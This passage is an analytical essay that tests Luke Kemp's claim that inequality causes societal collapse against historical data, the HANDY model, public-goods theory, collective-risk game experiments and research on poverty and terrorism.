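Three conditions allowed such rulers to emerge, according to *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer's profile of Kemp. The first was a lootable resource, one that a ruler could easily see, steal and store, such as wheat or rice. The second was a weapon that a few people could monopolise, such as the bronze sword, which required scarce metals and skilled smiths. The third was "caged land", from which farmers could not easily escape. According to *Cursed by inequality* (2025), the Fairness Foundation's summary of a talk by Kemp, unequal states arose independently in only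 four regions, all of which grew lootable crops: the Near East, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. In Papua New Guinea people grew taro and bananas, which are hard to store or tax, and no comparable elites formed.

Once a hierarchy exists, the wealthy can use their wealth to gain power and their power to gain more wealth. In Kemp's account, rulers then take more and more from the population, corruption spreads, and ordinary people have fewer reserves and less reason to defend the state. Inequality therefore makes the society vulnerable to collapse, but the trigger is usually something else, such as a drought or invasion that it could once have survived.

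Kemp's opening example is Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi that grew to 10,000–15,000 people around 1050–1100, soon after corn reached the area. One of its mounds contains 272 burials, many of them victims of ritual sacrifice. A few decades after the city's peak, people abandoned a farming complex that had supplied it, and others built a defensive wall around the city's centre. Half the population left within fifty years, and little more than a century later the site was empty. Kemp suggests that people wanted to forget Cahokia, because Native Americans in the area have no stories about it. But the city left no written records, so researchers can only infer why people left. Archaeologists have found deliberately destroyed palaces and temples elsewhere, which are better evidence of revolt.

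Many ordinary people may have gained from such collapses, because they stopped paying tribute and could farm somewhere else. Kemp thinks a modern collapse would be far worse. Most people now depend on the same global network of industry and trade, so they would have nowhere to go, and states might use nuclear weapons as they fell apart. He dates this change to about 1950. His one earlier example of a connected system failing is a network of Bronze Age states from Greece to Mesopotamia, which began to break down around 1200 BCE and was gone within a century.

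### What the data record

Kemp compiled Moros (short for "Mortality of States"), a dataset of about 300 states, drawing partly on Seshat, a historical database of more than 862 political units. *‘Self-termination is most likely’* (Carrington, 2025) reports that Kemp's book as a whole covers more than 400 societies. By Kemp's count, the average state lasted 326 years, and the average empire of more than a million square kilometres lasted 155.

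These figures describe how long states lasted, and most states did not end in a societal collapse. Kemp counts an event as a societal collapse only if several systems of power break down together, relatively quickly and for a long time. Government, the economy and population all have to shrink. The fall of a dynasty would not count if its successor kept the same tax collectors and cities. The Great Depression would not count either, because only the economy collapsed.

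The phrase "relatively quickly" leaves room for judgement. Cahokia lost half its people in fifty years, while the Western Roman Empire took generations to fall. The judgement also depends on the region. Someone born in Roman Britain in 360 would have seen the towns, the coinage and the army disappear by the age of sixty, whereas an aristocrat in southern France might have noticed only a change in who collected his taxes. Stephen Riggins, in his review of Kemp's *Goliath's Curse* for *Peace Magazine* (2026), doubts that one theory can explain both fast and slow collapses. Kemp accepts that collapses vary widely and that many historians now prefer the word "transformation", but he maintains that collapses share a pattern.

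Riggins also thinks Kemp exaggerates the harm done by inequality. Kemp criticises earlier writers for relying on a few dramatic examples, often islands, and a list of 300 states is a good way to avoid that problem. But lifespans alone are not evidence about inequality. Very large empires may have been short-lived because they were unequal, or because they had long borders and slow communications.

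The talk makes the stronger claim that rising inequality lay behind every major collapse. Nobody can establish this by studying collapses alone. If 90% of farming states were very unequal, about 90% of those that collapsed would have been very unequal even if inequality made no difference. A better test is to compare equal and unequal societies that faced the same shock. Kemp's most important evidence is therefore his claim that more egalitarian societies often survived environmental shocks. This evidence would be stronger if the equal and unequal societies were similar in size, since a village can move to a wetter valley more easily than an empire can.

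### Which came first

Kemp cites *The Great Leveler* by the historian Walter Scheidel, though its thesis raises a difficulty for his own argument. As Cremer and Kemp summarise it, wealth inequality within countries keeps rising until a state collapse, a pandemic, a revolution or a war of mass mobilisation reduces it. The Black Death, for example, killed so many workers that the survivors could demand higher wages.

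Scheidel argues that disasters reduce inequality, while Kemp mainly argues that inequality makes disaster more likely. Both could be true. But if Scheidel is right, high inequality before a collapse is poor evidence that inequality caused it. Suppose inequality rises for three centuries, and then an invader with better cavalry destroys the state. Historians will find that inequality peaked just before the collapse, even though it played no part in the defeat.

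Kemp's data on the age of states also fit more than one explanation. He found that states became more likely to end over their first 200 years, after which the risk stayed high. Growing inequality could explain this if it usually levelled off after about two centuries, but so could exhausted soil, mounting debts or a growing number of enemies.

### A model of collapse with and without elites

A mathematical model avoids the problem of missing records, because its designers can add an elite to an otherwise identical society. Motesharrei, Rivas and Kalnay (2014), in *Human and nature dynamics (HANDY)*, adapted a standard model of wolves and rabbits, with people as the predators and natural resources as the prey. They then divided the people into commoners, who do all the productive work, and elites, who live on what commoners produce. Four equations give the change in each quantity per year:

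- Commoners: dx_C/dt = β_C·x_C − α_C·x_C
- Elites: dx_E/dt = β_E·x_E − α_E·x_E
- Nature: dy/dt = γy(λ − y) − δ·x_C·y
- Stored wealth: dw/dt = δ·x_C·y − C_C − C_E

In the first two equations, β is the birth rate and α the death rate. In the third, nature regrows at a speed set by γ, up to a maximum of λ, and each commoner depletes it at a rate δ. Whatever commoners extract becomes stored wealth, from which the two classes consume C_C and C_E. A commoner receives a subsistence wage s, and a member of the elite receives κ times as much.

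In a model by Motesharrei and colleagues, everyone's payments shrink in proportion when stored wealth falls below a threshold. Commoners' death rate then starts rising from 1% a year towards a famine rate of 7%. If elites are paid 100 times as much as commoners, they still receive more than a subsistence wage until payments have fallen by 99%. The researchers suggest this delay might explain why past elites seemed oblivious to an approaching disaster.

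The table gives the main runs. Here δ* is the rate of depletion that supports the largest lasting population in a society without elites.

| Society | Depletion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No elites | δ* | Smooth growth to the largest sustainable population |
| No elites | 2.5 δ* | Overshoot, then a smaller stable population |
| No elites | 4 δ* | Repeated booms and collapses |
| No elites | 5.5 δ* | Permanent collapse |
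| Elites paid 100 times as much | δ* | Commoners starve, elites follow, nature recovers |
| Elites paid 100 times as much | 15 δ* | Fast, permanent collapse |
| Elites paid 10 times as much, with different birth rates | Best rate for that society | Stable population |

Equality does not protect a society that uses up its resources, as the fourth run shows. In a further set of runs, workers share their output equally with people who don't work, and heavy depletion destroys that society too unless people work less on average. Motesharrei and colleagues conclude that either overuse of nature or strong inequality can cause a collapse on its own.

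The fifth run matters most for inequality, and its result follows from an assumption about births. Both classes have a birth rate of 3% a year, but well-fed elites die at only 1%, so their number grows by 2% a year. The run begins with 0.001 elites, which is a mathematical starting value and not a real population. At 2% a year, this becomes about 20 people after 500 years and 500 people after roughly 660. Those 500 would claim as much as 50,000 commoners on full wages, which is all that nature can supply each year. In the model, children of the elite never become commoners, and elites never accept lower pay as their number grows.

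The equations allow a steady state with both classes only if

κ = (α_M − β_E)/(α_M − β_C)

where α_M is the famine death rate of 7%. With equal birth rates, the right-hand side is 1, so even an elite paid 1% more than everyone else would eventually ruin the society, though much more slowly. To make a society with κ = 10 stable, Motesharrei and colleagues set births at 6.5% for commoners and 2% for elites, since (7 − 2)/(7 − 6.5) = 10. Commoners in that society also die at 6.5% a year, which means an average life of about 15 years. A slight change in any of these rates would remove the steady state. The model therefore can't tell a real government how much inequality is safe.

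Motesharrei and colleagues present HANDY as a tool for "thought experiments" and did not fit it to any particular society. They acknowledge that κ should change with the balance of power between classes. They also assume that new technology has no overall effect on resource use and combine forests, oil and sunlight into one quantity. The World Socialist Web Site (2014) objected that a universal formula disregards history and oversimplifies modern capitalism. Motesharrei and colleagues also offer Easter Island as a possible case of people exhausting nature, but Wismayer reports that later research has debunked the best-known version of that story.

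Even a well-calibrated HANDY model would provide little information about catastrophic technology. It does not include weapons, laboratories or rival states, and scarcity is the only cause of early death in it.

### From agrarian states to industrial ones

The same degree of inequality can mean starvation in one economy and modest comfort in another. In his talk, Kemp cited a review of 28 pre-modern states whose inequality averaged 77% of the theoretical maximum. That maximum is the inequality that would exist if a tiny elite took everything beyond what the rest needed to stay alive. If average income is m times subsistence, the highest possible Gini coefficient is

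G_max = (m − 1)/m

In a farming state where average income is twice subsistence, the highest Gini coefficient possible without pushing anyone below subsistence is 0.5. A state at 77% of that maximum has a Gini of about 0.385, almost exactly the figure for the United States in 2017. But if the average American income is fifty times subsistence, the American maximum is 0.98, and 0.385 is 39% of it. A drought in the farming state could kill people who had no reserves, while poor Americans face serious hardship but are rarely threatened with famine by a bad harvest.

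This weakens the part of Kemp's argument that depends on hunger and empty granaries. It matters less for his argument about political power, because billionaires can buy influence even when other people are well fed. Riggins goes further and suggests that past collapses may be no guide to the future at all. He also notes that Kemp calls the modern world an intensification of the past but contradicts this elsewhere. Kemp would probably reply that the causes of collapse are the same, but hierarchies that once ruined a city can now ruin the planet. Riggins still finds the book more relevant to ecological dangers than to nuclear war.

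### Whether a few powerful groups create the danger

Kemp also rejects the idea that humanity as a whole is recklessly inventing its own destruction. In his talk, he said that two countries hold 85% of nuclear stockpiles, three companies dominate AI, and fewer than 60 companies account for 80% of greenhouse gas emissions since the Paris Agreement. Cremer and Kemp call military-industrial complexes, huge technology firms and powerful states "Agents of Doom". They add that these groups are often the ones that would run the surveillance systems Bostrom considers.

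The risk from a technology usually grows as more independent actors hold it, and having few holders does not by itself make it dangerous. The argument therefore supports making powerful groups answerable to others, but not giving everyone the same capabilities.

The Soviet Union's record is hard to explain if income inequality causes these dangers. Most estimates for the 1980s put its Gini coefficient between 0.25 and 0.30, close to Sweden's today. These figures miss some privileges, such as special shops for officials, but the country had no billionaires and no private arms companies. It still built up about 40,000 nuclear warheads, more than any other country has had, and ran its secret biological weapons programme. China under Mao also had fairly low income inequality when it tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964.

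Kemp can reply that societies must equalise all four kinds of power, and that a few Soviet leaders controlled the army, the newspapers and every important decision. This reply is plausible, but it changes the remedy. A more equal distribution of income would not have stopped the Soviet programmes, whereas an independent parliament or press might have. The reply also risks becoming impossible to refute, since every state that builds nuclear weapons has an army and keeps secrets. Testing it would require measuring how concentrated power was in a country before looking at which weapons that country built.

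Sweden also had low inequality, and it worked towards a nuclear weapon in the 1950s, but it had free elections and a public argument about the bomb. It gave up the idea in the 1960s. Democratic debate probably contributed, though so did the cost and the hope of American protection.

### Democratic control of risky decisions

Cremer and Kemp give three reasons for letting the public decide which catastrophic risks to take. Everyone would share the consequences, so everyone has a claim to be heard. Large, varied groups also tend to make better judgements than small groups of similar people. Finally, voters can block dangerous plans, since they are unlikely to accept one that might kill many of them.

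The second reason is partly mathematical. Suppose the true chance of an accident is 10%. Three experts who trained together guess 14%, 15% and 16%, so their average is 5 points too high. Three citizens guess 0%, 12% and 20%. Two of them are further off than any of the experts, but their average is 10.7% because their errors are in different directions. If all three citizens had relied on one official who was hiding the danger, they would probably have made the same mistake.

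Secrecy is therefore a serious obstacle. Cremer and Kemp argue that nuclear weapons made the United States less democratic because they led to unprecedented secrecy and gave the president sole power to launch an attack. Secrecy is also one reply to the objection that democracies built the first atomic bombs, since voters knew nothing about the project. But in a Gallup poll taken days after the bombing of Hiroshima, 85% of Americans supported the use of the bomb. Cremer and Kemp cite later surveys that found little public support for using nuclear weapons, so opinion may be more cautious in peacetime than in war.

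One study found that natural disasters killed more people where governments had more emergency powers, after allowing for the severity of the disaster. This counts against the assumption that leaders need to act without constraints in a crisis.

A national vote would not remove the pressures that lead states to free-ride or race, so an assembly could decide to race, just as a cabinet would.

### Citizens' assemblies and a limit on wealth

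Kemp wants societies to make major decisions through citizens' assemblies and juries, using digital tools to involve many people. The Irish Times' review *Goliath's Curse* (2025) calls the book powerful if uneven and highlights his praise for Ireland's Citizens' Assembly. Stanford University's *Why democracy may be our best defense against collapse* reports that in April 2026 he proposed giving juries briefed by experts a say over technologies such as AI, instead of leaving the decisions to private companies.

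Interviewed for the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime*, Kemp imagines a jury overseeing the fossil fuel companies when they learned how much damage their products would do. He is confident it would not have let them hide the information. Such a jury would need the legal right to see internal documents, and governments would have to extend that right to weapons laboratories for it to oversee the most dangerous research.

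His other main proposal is to cap personal wealth at $10 million, because he expects richer people to rig the democratic system. At the talk, Danny Sriskandarajah of the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, suggested that citizens' assemblies could choose the exact limit.

A wealth cap would sharply reduce what any one person could spend on lobbying or buying newspapers. Its effect on dangerous technology is less clear. A company worth $1 trillion would need at least 100,000 owners, so no founder could control it through shares alone. But its managers would still answer to owners who wanted profits, and the company would still face the same competitors. If the money above the limit went to a government that already controlled the army and the police, the cap could concentrate power further. Kemp's reforms therefore depend on one another, and a country that adopted only the cap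 might end up no safer.

### Whether inequality can fall peacefully

Scheidel argues that only catastrophes have ever reduced inequality much. This is a problem for anyone who thinks redistribution is necessary to prevent a catastrophe, because it implies that the redistribution would come only after one.

Some countries have become more equal without a war or a revolution. Brazil's Gini coefficient fell by several points in the 2000s, helped by higher minimum wages and payments to poor families. Sweden stayed out of both world wars and still became one of the world's most equal countries, although the threat of war may have made high taxes easier to accept. Taxes and transfers also narrow income gaps considerably in many rich countries. But these examples mostly concern income, while Scheidel's thesis, as Cremer and Kemp describe it, concerns wealth, which governments have found harder to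 redistribute. None of the examples comes close to a $10 million limit on wealth.

Kemp doubts that elites will give up much voluntarily. He regards most reforms from above as temporary measures that delayed collapse, and he puts his hope in mass movements. His example of lasting change is ancient Athens, which adopted direct democracy after an internal revolt and chose many officials by lottery. But Athens excluded women and slaves from its democracy, and the revolt resembles Scheidel's violent levellers more than peaceful reform.

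A modern collapse does not always make a country more equal. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, inequality in Russia rose steeply as a few businessmen acquired its oil and metals. The breakup also left the Soviet nuclear arsenal spread across four countries.

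## Experiments and models on unequal groups facing a shared danger

No one can test whether Cahokia would have lasted longer if its corn had been divided more fairly, but economists can study similar questions on a small scale. They can calculate what people with unequal wealth would pay to avoid a shared danger, or divide money among volunteers and observe what they do. The calculations pose a problem for the argument that more equality would make people safer.

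### Models in which inequality does no harm

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that a group is more likely to get a public good if one member has so much to gain that it will pay for everyone. If a system for detecting pathogens costs €10 billion and is worth only €1 billion to each country, no country will build it. But if it is worth €12 billion to one large country, that country will build it because it would still gain €2 billion after paying the full cost. Every country would then benefit from the system, although it is unfair that the others pay nothing.

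Smaller differences in wealth may not matter at all. Warr (1983), in *The private provision of a public good*, proved that when people pay voluntarily for a single public good, moving income among the people who are paying doesn't change the total they provide. Suppose person i has income y_i and pays g_i towards a total of G. For someone who is paying, the best amount to keep for private spending depends only on G (and on prices, which stay fixed), so y_i − g_i = f_i(G). Adding this up for everyone gives

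Y − G = Σ f_i(G)

where Y is the group's total income. Individual incomes have dropped out of the equation, so only total income affects G. Someone who loses €5 pays €5 less, and whoever receives the €5 pays €5 more. Economists call this the neutrality theorem, and it holds even if some people care much more about the public good than others.

A two-player example illustrates both the theorem and its limits. Each player wants to maximise x·G, where x is the wealth the player keeps and G is the total that both pay for safety. Multiplying them makes sense if G represents the chance of survival, since money is only useful to a survivor. For each small unit a player pays, x·G falls by G because the player keeps less, and rises by x because the total grows, so each player goes on paying until x = G. If both pay, each keeps an amount equal to G, so out of their combined wealth of 24, each player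 keeps 8 and the other 8 goes to safety.

| Wealth | Payments | Wealth kept | Total for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 and 12 | 4 and 4 | 8 and 8 | 8 |
| 14 and 10 | 6 and 2 | 8 and 8 | 8 |
| 18 and 6 | 9 and 0 | 9 and 6 | 9 |
| 24 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 12 and 0 | 12 |

In the third row, the poorer player starts with less than 8 and so pays nothing towards safety, while the richer player divides 18 equally between safety and private spending. Equalising their wealth would therefore reduce total safety spending from 9 to 8, but the poorer player's score would rise from 6 × 9 = 54 to 8 × 8 = 64.

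Equal players still free-ride. If each paid 6 instead of 4, both would score 6 × 12 = 72, but each would be tempted to pay less. Without an agreement, the total paid reaches 12 only when one player owns everything.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), in *On the private provision of public goods*, showed more generally that a small redistribution among contributors doesn't change the total contributed, but a larger one can, by changing who contributes. Larger redistributions are probably more relevant in practice. According to the lecture notes *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), everyone is more likely to contribute when their wealth is similar. Countries differ greatly in wealth.

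The theorem also has conditions that governments may not meet. Warr notes that it doesn't extend directly to cases where everyone pays for several public goods at once. *Voluntary Contributions to a Public Good* shows that it depends on contributors ignoring their own effect on prices, which a large country might not do. According to Barbieri and Malueg, it can fail when contributors have private information, as governments usually do. It also assumes that payments add up, which is wrong for a weakest-link good.

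Still, the theorem did fairly well in the laboratory. In *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, experimenters moved income between group members without warning, sometimes making them more equal and sometimes less. Neither change affected the group's total contribution, although individuals adjusted their contributions by less than the theory predicts.

### The collective-risk game

Every payment adds a little safety in the two-player example, but in another kind of experiment, payments protect the group only if their total reaches a target. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave each of six players €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, the players kept whatever they hadn't paid. If it fell short, they risked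 losing everything they had left.

The fair share was €20, which left each player with €20. The table compares this with the expected payoff for a player who paid nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of loss if the group fails | Expected money after paying nothing | Money after paying a fair share and succeeding | Successful groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | €20 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
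| 10% | €36 | €20 | 0 of 10 |

At a 10% risk, failing made financial sense for the groups because the safeguard cost more than the expected loss. At a 90% risk, cooperating would have left everyone with five times as much money, yet half the groups still failed. Inequality did not cause these failures, since all the players had started with the same amount.

### Richer and poorer players

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, tested whether inequality makes this problem worse. They divided 240 students in Magdeburg into groups of six and set the chance of loss at 50%. A computer made the payments for the first three rounds, taking €2 per round from each player in equal groups. In unequal groups, it took €4 per round from three players and nothing from the other three. Every group therefore had €36 in the fund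 when players began making their own choices, but in unequal groups the rich players had €40 left and the poor players had €28.

In half of the groups, players could also announce twice during the game how much they planned to pay. These pledges were not binding.

| | Equal groups that succeeded | Unequal groups that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Without pledges | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| With pledges | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

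The fall from five successes to two is the most direct experimental evidence that inequality makes cooperation against a shared danger harder, but it is weak. If inequality made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would still occur by chance about 35% of the time.

Inequality may matter because of the game's payoffs. If everyone paid €2 in each of the seven remaining rounds, the group would succeed, and rich players would end with €26 and poor ones with €14. But a poor player who paid nothing and took the risk could also expect €14 on average. The poor therefore gained from success only if the rich paid more than the poor did. If the rich paid about €3 a round and the poor about €1, everyone would finish with roughly €20.

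Rich players in successful groups paid an average of €3.17 in the first round they controlled, compared with €2.06 in groups that failed. In a questionnaire afterwards, 90% of the poor players but only 62% of the rich ones thought that the rich should pay more.

These results give more support to asking rich countries to pay a larger share of the cost of a common safeguard than to equalising wealth first. Allowing pledges raised the number of successful unequal groups from two to six, while making the groups equal raised it from two to five. Each comparison involves only twenty groups, but pledging seems to have helped at least as much as equality. Players mostly kept their pledges. In the unequal groups, they pledged an average of €32.60 for the last three rounds and paid €31.80. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* also found that communication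 helped, even in culturally mixed groups, although it had no effect on committed free riders.

Inequality didn't prevent success in a later experiment by Vicens, Bueno-Guerra and colleagues (2018), reported in *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*. They recruited people aged 11 to 73 at a fair in Barcelona. In the unequal groups, the six players started with €20, €30, €40, €40, €50 and €60, and the chance of loss was 90%. All 26 unequal groups and all 24 equal groups reached the target, so the experiment cannot show whether inequality makes success harder. The organisers had promised to spend the fund on planting trees, which may have given players another reason to pay.

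The poorest players gave 71.4% of their money and the richest gave 46.6%. Two-thirds of players agreed that people with more should contribute more. But among players with €60, those who firmly believed in proportional payment gave €2.60 a round, while the rest gave €3.05. Vicens and colleagues suggest that in a longer game the poor might get tired of paying so much and stop.

Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Is Not Enough*, found the same pattern in an online game. Each group had two players with £20 and two with £10, who faced a 50% chance of loss if the group missed a £30 target. Wealth was assigned by a test score, by a lottery, or by one of the two without players knowing which. Between 75% and 90% of groups reached the target in each condition, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Poor players gave 62.3% of their money and rich players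 47.6%.

Before the game, the average player thought it fair for a rich player to pay £7.50 and a poor one £4.04. Those amounts add up to about £23 for the group, well short of the target. Poor players mainly made up the difference, giving 67.8% of their money in groups that succeeded and 40.0% in groups that failed. Inequality therefore rose more in the groups that succeeded.

This differs from the Magdeburg result, where success depended on the rich. This may be because the poor players in Magdeburg had visibly paid €12 each before the rich paid anything, which gave them a clear claim on the rich. In the online game, nobody had paid in advance.

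Vicens and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which rich players made up for missing payments by the poor when the group had intermediate targets to reach. In another experiment, people cooperated less when the richer players also faced less danger. Outside the laboratory, richer people often face less danger because they can buy protection.

### When players can buy their own protection

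*The private solution trap in collective action problems across 34 nations* (Malthouse, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with 7,504 participants, nearly all students, in 1,876 groups of four. Two members of each group received 120 units of money and the other two received 80. In each of ten rounds, each member could spend up to 20 units on a private solution, a public solution, or both.

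A private solution cost 60 units and protected only its buyer. The public solution cost 160 units in total and protected the whole group. Anyone with neither at the end lost everything. Real-world private solutions include flood defences, private firefighters and the vaccine stockpiles that some countries built up during the COVID-19 pandemic.

A group of four players began with 400 units. If it bought only the public solution, it kept 400 − 160 = 240. If all four players bought private protection, it kept 400 − 4 × 60 = 160. The public solution left the group with 80 more units, but it required trust, because a player who paid towards it could lose everything if the others paid too little.

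A calculation shows why the same game might tempt the rich more than the poor to buy private protection. Suppose a player wants the highest expected amount of money and can either buy private protection or pay an equal share of 40 units towards the public solution. A rich player keeps 60 units with private protection, or 80 if the public solution succeeds, so should rely on the public solution only if its chance of success is above 60/80, or 75%.

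| Starting wealth | Kept with private protection | Kept if the public solution succeeds | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 60 | 80 | 75% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 67% |
| 80 | 20 | 40 | 50% |

In the actual experiment, 61% of groups (1,151) reached the public solution. At that success rate, a rich player facing this simplified choice does better with private protection, while a poor player does better relying on the group.

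The players broadly behaved this way. Rich players bought private protection more often than poor players (62.1% against 32.0%), and did so in all 34 countries. On average, rich players paid 31.3% of their wealth towards the public solution (37.6 units) and poor players paid 39.8% (31.8 units). Before the game, participants had said that a fair share would be 42.7% for the rich and 40.3% for the poor. The rich fell well short of that share. If everyone had paid the fair share, each group would have raised about 167 units, enough to reach the target. In the 2023 game, paying what people considered fair would not have been enough.

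Many groups paid for both solutions. In four-fifths of the groups that reached the public solution, at least one member had also bought private protection. A group with two such members kept at most 120 units instead of 240. The average group kept 86, and only 15 of the 1,876 groups kept the full 240.

Some players in groups that missed the public target lost everything. This happened to 15.7% of poor players and 6.4% of rich ones. Malthouse and colleagues report that the average Gini coefficient within groups rose from 0.10 to 0.71, excluding groups in which everyone lost everything. A rise that large is puzzling. The usual formula gives at most 0.75 for four people, so an average of 0.71 would mean that one player typically ended with over nine-tenths of the group's money. That is hard to reconcile with the 61% of groups in which everyone kept whatever they hadn't spent. The difference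 between the rates at which rich and poor players lost everything is easier to interpret.

Whether players had earned their wealth in an arithmetic test or won it in a lottery made little difference. National levels of trust did not explain the results either, although the share of people who say that most others can be trusted ranged from 4.5% in Colombia to 73.9% in Denmark. Groups did better in countries whose cultures emphasise harmony and worse in those that emphasise hierarchy. This finding comes from an exploratory comparison of 30 countries, so it is less certain than the difference between rich and poor players.

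Early payments predicted success everywhere. Each additional unit that a group paid in the first round was associated with 11% higher odds of reaching the public solution. Groups also did better when they had more "conditional cooperators", people who paid more after others had paid more.

Every group in the study was unequal, so the results don't establish that inequality made groups less likely to succeed. The study shows how being rich affects a player's choices, but showing how equality affects a group would have required groups whose members had 100 units each. The table above suggests that the effect could go either way. In an unequal group, the two rich players would buy private protection whether everyone expected the public solution to succeed with a probability of 70% or 60%. In an equal group, nobody would buy it at 70%, but all four players would at 60%.

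Limiting private protection might help more reliably. Malthouse and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with a similar game, in which groups were often willing to abolish private solutions. They then supported the public solution more and became less unequal. This is evidence for institutional reform, because the groups changed a rule and the players' starting wealth could stay the same. But the experimenters could make sure that nobody broke the rule, which no one can do for a ban on countries hoarding vaccines.

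### Why the theory and the experiments disagree

In the two-player model, players who contribute are left with equal amounts, so the rich give a much larger share of their wealth. If the players start with 14 and 10 units, the richer one gives 43% and the poorer one 20%. In most experiments with unequal players, however, the rich give more money but a smaller share of their wealth than the poor.

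One reason is that people have other ideas of fairness. Vicens and colleagues distinguish three rules that players in their game might have followed.

| Rule | Player with €20 pays | Player with €60 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays the same amount | €20 | €20 |
| Everyone keeps the same amount | €0 | €40 |
| Everyone pays the same share | €10 | €30 |
| Actual average | about €14 | about €28 |

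If everyone starts with €40, each player owes €20 under all three rules, so the players have no reason to argue over which rule to follow. When they start with unequal amounts, the rules conflict, and each player can choose the one that suits them. Inequality could plausibly hinder cooperation in this way even when everyone wants to avoid the disaster, and the neutrality theorem doesn't account for this.

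Another reason is the fixed target. Suppose that each euro in the 2008 game's fund had instead cut the 90% risk by 0.75 percentage points, so that €120 would have removed it entirely. Players who wanted the most money for themselves would have paid only about €3.80 each, leaving a 73% risk of disaster. With a fixed target, nobody gains by paying less than €20 if everyone else pays €20, because the fund would miss the target and the risk would stay at 90%. The players' main problem is therefore agreeing on how much each of them pays.

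The gradual version has the same mathematical form as the two-player example, since a player's expected money is the amount kept times the chance of keeping it. Modest transfers among the players who were paying would therefore not change the total. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, find more generally that whether cooperation is feasible depends strongly on how risk falls as contributions rise. So the theory and the experiments may both be right, but about different dangers. A vaccination campaign that must pass a threshold to stop an outbreak is more like the experimental game, while each additional laboratory inspection probably reduces the risk of a leak a little, as in the model.

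The experiments also leave Olson's argument untested, because no player in any of these unequal groups could have paid for the public solution alone. Even the richest players in the 2026 study had only 120 units, and the public solution cost 160. No player was in the position of a country that could afford to build a global early-warning system by itself and would gain enough from it to do so.

### What the games can and cannot show about states and weapons

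In some groups of the 2026 study, a lottery decided who was rich, so the study can show that wealth itself led players to buy more private protection.

However, the players earned an average of only £5.20, and people in real danger might panic and protect themselves first. The players also spent their own money, while a minister spends taxpayers' money and may lose an election for paying another country's share. Governments can threaten sanctions or offer a trade deal in return for a contribution, which the players could not do.

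The games may also make cooperation look too easy. Players knew exactly how much they had to pay to be safe, but nobody knows how much safety research would prevent an AI disaster. According to *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, cooperation holds up when people are unsure how bad a disaster would be, but collapses when they are unsure where the danger begins. This problem would remain even if the world divided its wealth equally.

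In another respect, the 2008 game was harsher than reality. Its groups had to give up half their money to be safe, but at a 10% risk, a safeguard was worth buying only if it cost each player less than €4. Real safeguards, such as screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, cost a tiny fraction of world income, so the groups' failure at 10% is a poor guide to whether countries would pay for them.

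The biggest difference is that players in these games can fail to help one another but cannot attack one another, and nobody profits from another player's loss. The games are therefore reasonable models of paying for disease monitoring or safety research, but much worse models of an arms race, in which a government builds a dangerous weapon because it fears what its rival will do. A rich government that paid its full share towards a common fund might still refuse to give up its missiles.

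The effect of private protection also depends on the danger. A rich country might get through a pandemic with its own vaccines, so its leaders could neglect the global effort, as the rich players did. A missile shield would protect its owner but endanger others if it led rivals to build more missiles. No private protection would work against a disaster that killed everyone, so a rich country would have as much reason as a poor one to pay for the common safeguard, unless its leaders believed they could survive in a bunker.

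## Whether poverty and grievance lead to the misuse of dangerous technology

Unlike the players in these experiments, none of whom wanted the disaster to happen, some people want to kill on a large scale, and redistribution might reduce their number. The argument is that poverty and humiliation make people willing to do mass harm, technology gives them the means, and a fairer world would therefore contain fewer attackers. Many politicians took this view after the 11 September 2001 attacks. *Rooted in Poverty?* (Piazza, 2006) cites a January 2002 speech in which Bill Clinton urged American policymakers to protect national security by reducing international disparities in wealth.

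The expected number of successful attackers depends on three factors:

A = N × w × (1 − b)

The number of catastrophic attacks depends on how many people are able to carry one out, what share of them want to, and what share of would-be attackers are stopped. Advocates of redistribution hope to reduce the share who want to attack. But that share includes only people who have the means, so a policy that calms the anger of people who could never make a weapon has no effect on the number of attacks.

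### Who becomes a militant

*Education, Poverty and Terrorism* (Krueger and Malečková, 2003) used biographies from the group's newspaper to compare 129 Hezbollah fighters who died between 1982 and 1994 with other Lebanese people aged 15 to 38. About 28% of the fighters had been poor, compared with 33% of the population, and 47% had attended at least secondary school, compared with 38%. The difference in poverty could be due to chance, since the biographies gave enough information to judge poverty for only 50 fighters. Many of the men died attacking soldiers, which not everyone would call terrorism.

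Krueger and Malečková found similar patterns elsewhere. They cited work by Claude Berrebi showing that Palestinian suicide bombers were less likely than other Palestinians to come from poor families and more likely to have finished high school. They also listed 27 members of a Jewish underground that attacked Palestinians in the early 1980s, including teachers, engineers, a chemist and a combat pilot. In a December 2001 poll of Palestinians, 74% of unemployed people supported armed attacks on Israeli targets, compared with 87% of merchants, farmers and professionals.

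Data on attackers describe the people armed groups selected, who may differ from those who volunteered. A Hamas leader complained to one interviewer that so many young men wanted suicide missions that it was hard to choose among them. Suppose half of a population is poor, and 800 poor people and 200 better-off people volunteer for 20 places. If the group prefers educated recruits and takes 15 of the better-off, only a quarter of the attackers will be poor, although poor people were four times as likely to volunteer. Selection therefore weakens the evidence that poverty doesn't motivate people, but it doesn't help the argument for redistribution much, because halving the number of poor volunteers would still leave 600 candidates for 20 places.

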